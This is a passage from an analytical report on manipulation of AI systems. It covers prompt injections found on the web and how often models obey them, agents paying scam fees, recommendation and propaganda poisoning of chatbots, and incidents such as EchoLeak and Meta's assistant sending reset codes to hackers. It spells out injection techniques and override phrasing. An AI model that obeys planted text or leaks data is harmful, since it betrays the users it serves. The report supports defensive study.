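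### Newer driving software and robotaxis

Driver assistance is changing faster than researchers are testing it. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a shift towards end-to-end driving, in which one large learned model takes over much of what separate, partly hand-written programs used to do. Tesla already sells such a system in North America, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, and other carmakers plan to follow. Tesla's system requires the driver to stay attentive. In cars with end-to-end systems, a dashboard icon may not reliably show what the car will do, so researchers would have to measure the car's steering and braking.

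Outsiders can test cars sold to the public without access to the maker's code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a track test in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving passed all ten sampled cases. The cases involved a dummy car turning left across the Tesla's path and a child dummy crossing the road. The test covered ordinary driving and included no attempts to deceive the car.

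None of the tests on finished cars described here involved a robotaxi, and none measured how a current end-to-end system drives when someone alters a sign. Results from ordinary cars can't fill this gap. A robotaxi's map may contradict a false sign, whereas the signs on the parking roof were not on any map. But if a robotaxi obeys a false sign, it has no driver to correct it. Public evidence about robotaxis comes mainly from incidents on the road, such as people disabling them with traffic cones or booking many at once.

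### What cybersecurity rules require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs (2023) counted 58 contracting parties that applied it. A maker must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development until the last vehicles of a type leave the road. It must also assess the risks to each type, protect against them and test the protections. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle itself or together with the maker, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the maker must monitor attacks and report at least once a year.

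The regulation covers some ways of misleading a sensor from outside. Its list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A laser aimed at a LiDAR fits reasonably well into this list, which does not mention altered signs or road markings.

Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask about stickers. A maker might reply that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and that a sticker leaves these intact. The prescribed remedies also fit poorly. To guard against false messages, the vehicle must verify that messages are authentic, but a stop sign has no digital signature to check. For falsified driving data, the regulation suggests comparing information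 from different sources, which would be more useful against stickers.

The United States does not apply this regulation, and California sets its own conditions for autonomous vehicles. California's 2018 deployment rules required makers to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions and false control commands. It is unclear whether altering a road sign counts as any of these.

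California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a comprehensive update of its regulations in April 2026. Inside Global Tech describes stricter requirements for permits, reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a vehicle is safe enough to use. A maker could include tests with altered signs in its safety case, but a general duty to show that a vehicle is safe does not guarantee that anyone has tested it against such attacks. The permits apply only to autonomous vehicles, so they would not cover driver-assistance systems like those in the sign tests.

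## Scans of the web for planted instructions

Researchers can search public archives, which hold copies of billions of web pages, for planted instructions, whereas nobody can check every road for altered signs. These searches find texts that other people wrote for their own purposes, unlike the attacks in contests and car tests, which came from people who wanted to see what was possible.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

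Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). The researchers collected phrases from published attacks, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by swapping in synonyms. A program then searched for these phrases in every page and its headers (information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display).

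The program found 27,860 matches, but many were in material such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches, examined them in context and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system. They accepted matches in headers without this check, because ordinary headers are very unlikely to contain such phrases. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, so the rate was

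9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across an injection about once every four months. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were rarer on the most popular websites, which should lower the risk for most users. But an attacker can push a page containing an injection up the search results so that agents find it.

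The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. They searched these two sources only for known phrases, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

The 12,075 injections in Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts, so a count of injections can rise by hundreds when one site owner adds a line to every page. In the combined collection, 54 templates cover 95 per cent of the injections. Half of its 2,042 hosts used the same template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely.

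Site operators themselves planted 80.6 per cent of the injections found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that other people had published through a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections, or 1.8 per cent, were in comments and similar contributions from users, which is how a stranger would attack the kitchen shop's chatbot. But those 220 came from 81 of the 285 hosts, so more than a quarter of the affected websites had injections in users' text.

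### What the search could not find

The search could find only wording the researchers expected. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections try to replace the model's task outright, but this is partly a result of the phrases they chose to search for. The search would miss plain falsehoods, such as the fake review about refund periods, and could miss instructions that were disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images. Common Crawl contains little from social media or pages that require a login.

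A website can also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows an archive. Some sites already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a study for the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) scanned 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. In 139 cases, the site's headers recorded whether it had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Such a site could send an injection only to the agents it wants to attack, and an archive would not record it.

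Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their counts as a lower bound on explicit text injections. How far the true number exceeds it is unknown.

### What the authors of the injections wanted

The researchers grouped the injections by meaning and gave each group one or more labels for its aim.

| Aim | Injections with this label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Return random numbers instead of a summary |
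| Data protection | 4,093 | Don't use this person's details or train on this text |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain phrase that gives away a machine-written reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | Recommend this product or cite this page as the authority |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

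The labels add up to 20,249, which is 4,862 more than the number of injections, because one text can have several aims. One injection tells a model to return random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains on the website gives up their own intellectual property. Khodayari and colleagues list it as an example of data protection, but the first half is disruption. Adding up the rows therefore doesn't give the number of attackers or defenders.

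All but a few hundred of the 8,894 disruptive injections simply tried to make the model produce rubbish, and 157 contained commands such as deleting a database. The figure for reputation manipulation depends heavily on one website, which supplied 541 nearly identical instructions to treat its pages as the authoritative source. Attempts to steal data were very rare on the public web, but the 13 cases may still matter because most targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to private records.

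### Site owners who sabotage AI visitors

If an attack is any deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, a site owner who tells scrapers (programs that collect text from websites) to return random numbers is an attacker. Many owners would call this self-defence, because AI agents don't consistently respect robots.txt, the file owners have long used to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid.

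Researchers classify the same text differently. One blog post hides an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which Khodayari and colleagues count as offensive disruption. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the same instruction the lowest of four severity ratings, which covers actions whose intent is "playful, protective or non-malicious".

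The weakness of the self-defence argument is that the same instruction can affect both a company collecting training data and a person who has asked an assistant to summarise the page. That person has done nothing to the site owner but may still get a useless answer, as they would from any other interruption.

Planted instructions are better judged by what would happen if a model obeyed them than by the site owner's motive. If a model obeys a request not to crawl the site, the visitor loses only that page. In its own scan, Google found a more aggressive instruction that lures AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Unit 42 found a site that tells scrapers to stop and adds commands to delete every file on the machine and crash it. The owner may have meant these commands as protection, but an agent that obeyed them could destroy the files of someone who only wanted a summary,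 so it is reasonable to call them an attack whoever owns the page.

Instructions meant to detect AI visitors are usually milder. Some job advertisements include a line telling AI systems to begin the application by admitting that a bot wrote it, with a note asking human applicants to ignore the line. Other sites include instructions for agents to contact a particular address, and an agent that does so reveals that it has read and obeyed the text.

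Defenders can use the same technique against agents that are trying to break in. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests in which deceptive prompts led attacking agents to decoys and dead ends. The prompts cut the attackers' success by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. This use is much easier to justify, because an agent that encounters the text is probably somewhere it isn't authorised to be.

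### Whether models obey what is already on the web

To measure how often planted instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and read every answer. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or about 1.6 per cent.

| Page format | What the model received | Obeyed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
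|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words alone | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including tags, scripts and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that a passage is hidden. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows this with a small experiment. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants. Software that extracts text from web pages dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description. It passed on the other four as ordinary text, including one written in white on a white background and one in a block that browsers don't display. A person reading the page saw a charge of £52, while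 the model also received an instruction to say that the service was free.

Extraction therefore keeps out some injections completely but makes the remaining ones look like the rest of the page. If some of the 100 injections were in headers or comments, they may never have reached the model as plain text. The rate among those that did would then be higher than 3.9 per cent.

The low rates for HTML and raw responses also need some caution. These formats can be many times longer than the visible text, and some pages were too long for a model to process, which doesn't show that the model resisted the injection. Leaving out these failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4 per cent for HTML and about 0.3 per cent for raw responses. Unless the failed pages contained unusually effective injections, page length explains only a small part of the difference from plain text. The failures also show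 that an overlong page can interrupt an assistant.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, obeyed the planted instructions in 8 per cent of plain-text runs and 4.2 per cent of all runs. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in 0.6 per cent of all runs, a figure based on only five successful attacks in 800 runs. It also understates their risk on plain text, where every group except the small models obeyed in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of runs.

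The closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, more often than any other group. But in six cases, a model warned the user about the planted instruction and still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

These results apply only to summaries. The models had no tools, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would delete a database or send an email. The rates resemble those of the 2026 injection contest, but contestants refined their texts to trigger specific harmful actions, whereas many of the web texts are jokes that their authors probably never tested.

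The user's request can matter as much as the format in determining whether an agent follows planted instructions. Andrews put test instructions in a site's headers and had three Claude models visit it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the models found the headers but did not act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they acted on them in 7 of 9 runs. The test was very small, but people do ask agents to follow instructions on a web page, for example to install software.

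### Malicious cases

In April 2026, Google published a scan of several monthly editions of Common Crawl. This scan also began with a search for known phrases. Google's Gemini model then sorted the matches by purpose, and people checked the results. Google found many pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. It classed a smaller number of injections as malicious because they were meant to steal or destroy data.

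Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no totals. The figure counts attempts, most of which were unsophisticated. Google mainly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and it found no significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

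Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8 per cent already contained an injection. This figure doesn't contradict Google's, because it covers injections of every kind and leaves out pages whose owners had removed them.

Unit 42's March 2026 report describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data, which give a better idea of what criminals are trying. One page is meant to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another is meant to make it buy running shoes, and a third promotes a site that impersonates a betting company. The most elaborate page advertises military glasses with a fake discount and fabricated comments. It contains 24 injections, hidden in different ways, that tell an AI system for checking advertisements to approve the page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of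 such an attack working on an advertisement checker in actual use.

Data destruction made up 14.2 per cent of Unit 42's cases, whereas destructive and similar commands made up about 1 per cent of those in the academic study. The samples and categories differ. Unit 42 also doesn't say how many pages its systems examined, so its percentages can't show how often an agent would meet a page with such commands. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, which gives it some reason to emphasise the serious ones.

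Reports from different companies can also overlap, so adding up their lists would count some attackers more than once. For *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Forcepoint searched its own monitoring data for a few well-known phrases. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* links the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list to a group of ten similar sites, all connected to one account on the code-sharing site GitHub.

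Zscaler went further than the other companies by testing two live scams on 26 models. The first is fake software documentation with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence that they supposedly need to fix an error. Zscaler gave an agent a payment tool with no spending limit and no real money, and four of the models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

The second scam impersonates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it was given alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was given alone. No model accepted the fake when it could compare it with the real site. This suggests a fairly easy protection against fakes of well-known services, since an agent could look up the official address before trusting a page.

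These tests measure effects on models, but they don't show that anyone lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports financial losses from the two scams, but Zscaler documented none. The first scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the licence fee, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

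### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also tried to bias AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft described a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", which uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites. The button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saves this as a note, it has a planted memory like those in the laboratory experiments.

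Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found at least 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security firm. Some prompts contained complete advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website, one of them marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

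Most of the scans described above would probably miss these prompts, because they sound like normal requests and don't tell the model to ignore anything. The method also gets around training that ranks fetched documents below the user, because the text arrives as the user's own message.

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the notes or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence that biasing attacks are happening outside the laboratory. The companies have an obvious commercial motive, and the tools are free.

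### Job applications and academic papers

People also plant instructions in documents that software may evaluate. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections that promote a job candidate, on 23 hosts. One tells the screening system to give the candidate full marks in every category and take five points off everybody else. Unit 42 found a personal website with invisible text that tells AI systems to rate its owner as extremely qualified.

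Unit 42 also mentions "hire me" prompts in résumés and attempts to manipulate reviews of academic papers, which it groups with low-impact or anecdotal cases. A hidden line in a manuscript could bias the review if the reviewer pastes the file into a chatbot. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that white text on a white background has turned up in a US court filing.

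The 48 cases are a poor guide to how common hidden text is in résumés and manuscripts. Applicants send most résumés directly to employers, and authors upload manuscripts to journals' private systems, so neither usually appears in a public web archive. Employers and journals could search their own files for hidden text much more easily than outside researchers can.

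## Audits of chatbots for planted claims

Many attempts to bias a chatbot leave no sign that anyone tried to influence it, unlike white text in a résumé. The attacker publishes an ordinary-looking claim, which the chatbot may pick up from its training data or a live web search. Auditors count how many of the chatbot's answers repeat the claim.

### Why obscure subjects are easiest to capture

Researchers call a subject with very few good sources a data void. Suppose a chatbot reads the ten web pages that best match a question. If the question is whether vaccines are safe, an attacker's page will probably not be among the ten, because thousands of reliable pages also match. But there may be only six relevant pages on whether Russia has captured a certain Ukrainian village, all repeating the same Russian statement.

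An invented event usually starts in a data void, because journalists don't routinely report that something has not happened. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a village that Russian state media reported as captured. Mainstream outlets had no story about the capture because, according to GDI, it never happened. GDI asked the model Mistral Large the same question about Volnoye eight times. Some answers presented the capture as fact, while others said there was no evidence for it.

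### Two audits of the Pravda network

The main dispute about planted claims concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, therefore suspects that the network's operators are targeting AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

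NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. It asked about each claim in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles with false claims, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which explains some of the missing links.

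Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from the ten prompts about obscure details, and none came from the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

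Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because better sources are missing, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure because flooding the web with propaganda would also work mainly where there are few competing sources. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operation aimed at these data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. But copying everything takes little effort, and it fills data voids without anyone having to look for them.

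Leaked documents from another Russian operation are better evidence of intent. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The company planned imitation Wikipedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three imitation Wikipedias went online before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents don't show that any chatbot's answers changed, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that the people running such campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

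### Why the percentages differ

Question wording probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, so most of its 151 false answers could in principle have come from prompts designed to elicit them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that wording changed how often chatbots cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. Odessa Journal reports rates of slightly over 10 per cent for neutral questions and about 25 per cent for malicious ones.

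Timing may also matter. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which debunked several of the claims and could have filled some of the data voids. UTS (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal repeat of two NewsGuard prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

Both samples are also effectively smaller than they look. The researchers got the 416 answers by repeating 13 prompts 32 times each, and a different set of prompts could have given a noticeably different rate.

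Audits from 2026 show how much results depend on the choice of claims and scoring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, with no malign prompts. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the results of a test by Demos, a British think tank, which gave five models 50 claims from a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary force. GDI deliberately chose claims from data voids.

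| Audit | Claims and questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda claims, a third of prompts malign | Repeated the claim, even if the answer urged caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Pravda claims, most of them obscure | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Lurid claims from one sanctioned group | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 17% |
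| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Recent claims, neutral and leading questions | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims from data voids | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI, same answers | Claims from data voids | Presented the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

The last two rows describe the same answers. A chatbot that writes that only Russian state media report a capture repeats the claim but also gives the reader a good reason to doubt it.

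Refusals cause a similar problem. If NewsGuard had counted them as failures in March 2025, its failure rate would have been 52 per cent. NewsGuard later reported that the rate including refusals had improved from 49 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. But by August 2025 the chatbots had stopped refusing, so the whole 35 per cent consisted of false answers.

How often chatbots repeat false claims also depends on the language, partly because the available sources differ. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, using only neutral and leading questions. The chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. For claims about Taiwan, the rates were 38 per cent in Mandarin and 33 per cent in English, compared with 25 and 15 per cent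 for claims about the West. Lin and Blachez think the rates were higher for Taiwan because the international press covers Taiwanese local news thinly. Across both languages, the rates ranged from 13 per cent for ChatGPT to 40 per cent for DeepSeek.

A model adapted for a country does not necessarily resist propaganda against that country. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models built on the same base. When questioned in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian claims least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly.

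The companies mostly objected to the test conditions. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used a retired model that was never the public ChatGPT, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product. Google told NPR that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context. These objections are fair if the percentages are used to estimate what ordinary users see. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that four assistants cited almost 29,000 sources overall, but cited disinformation sources on the war in Ukraine only about 130 times.

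Unlike most audits, NPR's also checked the same questions on ordinary search engines and counted how often the relevant first-page results offered only false information. Chatbots left a false claim completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Replacing web search with a chatbot may therefore reduce a reader's exposure to planted claims.

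### Propaganda in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, which many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, then gave a large Meta model the opening sentences of known articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way, because most of its articles were newer than the model.

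Some propaganda never enters Common Crawl's archive. The text on one pro-Chinese network's pages appeared only after a browser ran a program, so Common Crawl's software saved empty pages. DFRLab's evidence is too weak to support its claim that Pravda's presence will "almost certainly" skew future models. Developers filter the archive before training, and memorising an article doesn't necessarily change a model's answers about the subject.

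Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, come closer to showing an effect. They gave an open model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. In two audits, they also found that commercial models answered such questions more positively in Chinese than in English. State media can make up a large part of the text available in smaller languages, including 17.8 per cent of Uyghur web data according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Most of this material was probably written to influence people, so its effect on models may be a by-product of censorship rather than an attack on AI.

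### Products and planted pages

Companies have a commercial reason to influence chatbots. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave a model a catalogue of invented coffee machines and asked it to recommend an affordable one. Adding an optimised string of text to one product's page made the model much more likely to put that product first, whether it had previously ranked second or hardly ever appeared. The machine-made string looked odd, so a shop could probably spot it.

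Readable changes to a web page also work. *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), by Aggarwal and colleagues, used a benchmark of 10,000 questions to test ways of rewriting pages. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40 per cent, while repeating keywords, an old search-engine trick, did little. Visibility means how much of the answer draws on the page and how early it appears, not how much the page sells.

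In 2024 the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool by building a page for a made-up camera and asking the tool whether the camera was worth buying. Hidden instructions on the page made the assessment wholly positive, and hidden fake reviews could improve it even without instructions.

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC's Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his own website, without hidden text, that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Google replied that its ranking systems keep search results 99 per cent free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. The test shows that planting a claim takes little effort in a complete data void, where no other pages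 cover the topic. It is much weaker evidence about questions such as which kettle to buy, where thousands of pages compete.

### Separating planting from ordinary error

Chatbots make many mistakes without an attacker's help. The newsletter Anchor Change reports another Demos study, in which AI services answered 34 per cent of questions about three Scottish constituencies with misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates. NewsGuard found almost the same rate for Pravda claims, so a high error rate alone is poor evidence that claims were planted.

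An audit can deal with this by adding control questions about equally obscure false claims that nobody has published. If chatbots accept 30 per cent of the planted claims and 20 per cent of the controls, planting explains about 10 of those 30 percentage points, provided that the two sets are otherwise alike. The percentages in the table above include both errors caused by planting and errors the chatbots would have made anyway.

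Researchers then need to find out how the claim reached the answer. If a chatbot repeats it with web search switched off, the cause may be training data or a tendency to agree with the question. According to their appendix, Alyukov and colleagues let the chatbots decide whether to search. This matches normal use but makes it harder to tell whether a claim came from the web or from the model itself. *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes a similar objection to the Demos audit, arguing that it can't distinguish live manipulation from material the model learned in training.

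A test by GDI with a very small sample suggests that a chatbot can cite a planted page and still have got the false claim from somewhere else. When GDI blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13).

Adding or removing a page gives the best evidence that it affects a chatbot's answers. Germain's ranking is convincing because the championship appeared nowhere else. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested a correction instead, asking chatbots the same questions before and after publishing it. Some answers improved, but others stayed wrong. Asking each question many times, about matched subjects with and without a new page, would guard against mistaking random variation or software updates for the page's effect. To test the effect of training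 data, researchers need two models whose training data differs only in the suspect text, and outsiders can't get such a pair from a commercial developer.

Chatbot audits don't identify the attacker. The French agency Viginum linked the Pravda network to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea by investigating the network rather than chatbots. Technical clues can also mislead. Demos treated a setting that permits long search previews as a sign of deliberate targeting, but flyingpenguin found the same setting on Demos's own website and traced it to a common WordPress plugin.

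### Where marketing becomes manipulation

Miller, who co-wrote the Demos audit, writes in *AI Manipulation* that more than 50 companies now offer to make clients more prominent in AI answers. Much of this work, called generative engine optimisation, is unobjectionable. For example, a kettle maker that publishes accurate test results in a form chatbots can easily read helps customers as well as itself. Fake reviews are already illegal in Britain and the United States, whether people or chatbots read them.

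The difficult cases lie between these. A kettle maker might publish a list of the ten best kettles with its own at the top. On the company's website, readers can see who wrote the list and discount it. If a chatbot says only that the kettle is "rated best", its users don't get that information, though the company may have hidden nothing. The chatbot's developer bears much of the responsibility. The company becomes more responsible if it publishes the list on 20 apparently independent sites, a technique Miller calls "synthetic laundering" when propagandists use it.

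It is reasonable to draw the line where a publisher invents facts or disguises who is behind them, so that a claim appears to have more independent support than it does. In the Microsoft case, buttons that secretly told assistants to remember a company as trustworthy crossed that line, even if everything the company published about itself was true. The same distinction applies to governments. Lin and Blachez found chatbots repeating a false story about a Taiwanese petition from both Xinhua, which openly belongs to the Chinese state, and AmigoNews.net, which is part of a network of 13 fake news sites. Viginum says Chinese state media employees run the network.

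## Reported attacks on chatbots and robotaxis

Audits rarely identify who planted a claim. Incident reports are often better at identifying who was responsible, because they usually start from a visible failure, such as a stolen account or a row of stationary cars, and because some attackers boast about what they did. The table lists the cases by the aim of the attack. Unlike the other cases, EchoLeak is a flaw that researchers found and demonstrated themselves.

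| Case | Aim | Who did it | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Corruption | Twitter users | Offensive posts, and Microsoft withdrew the chatbot within a day |
| EchoLeak, made public June 2025 | Corruption | Security researchers | No known victims |
| Instagram accounts, April to June 2026 | Corruption | Hackers | Meta notified at least 20,225 people |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Corruption, in part | Hackers the FBI links to North Korea | About $6.3 billion stolen |
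| Grok, May 2025 | Bias | Somebody with access to its instructions | Political claims in unrelated answers |
| ChatGPT, November 2023, and DeepSeek, January 2025 | Interruption | Operators of traffic floods | Outages and restricted sign-ups |
| Traffic cones in San Francisco, July 2023 | Interruption | Activists | Stationary robotaxis |
| Mass booking in San Francisco, July 2025 | Interruption | A software engineer and about 50 helpers | No rides within two blocks until morning |
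| Cones and eggs in Denver, autumn 2026 | Interruption | An unidentified man | About 30 episodes and $2,000 in cleaning |

### Tay and EchoLeak

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users set out to make it say offensive things, and within a day it was praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities. Microsoft took it offline and apologised. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, which it described as a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

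Many of the worst posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which is a simple form of direct injection. Others were Tay's own replies. A chatbot that picks up abuse from some users and later directs it at others has learned from poisoned data. Microsoft did not specify in its apology whether the vulnerability was the repeat function or this kind of learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than people often assume. The harm is well documented because the posts were public and thousands of people saved copies. Microsoft had run a similar chatbot in China, with about 40 million users, without a comparable disaster, so a good record with one group of users was a poor guide to how another would behave.

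Nine years later, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In the attack, which they called EchoLeak, an attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing text meant to manipulate Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. The planted text then led the model to include some of that material in its answer, in a form that sent it to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

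The researchers got past several protections, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links. EchoLeak was therefore a system-level success, unlike most of the contest results. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before Aim published the details in June 2025, and said that no customer had been affected. That is probably right, but it rests on Microsoft's own records, since a victim of such a theft would have seen only a normal answer and had no reason to complain.

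### The Instagram accounts

Hackers gained access to Instagram accounts through an assistant that Meta announced in March 2026 to help people with account problems on Facebook and Instagram. They asked it to send the password reset code for someone else's account to their own email address, and it did. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) lists Barack Obama's account among the high-profile ones affected.

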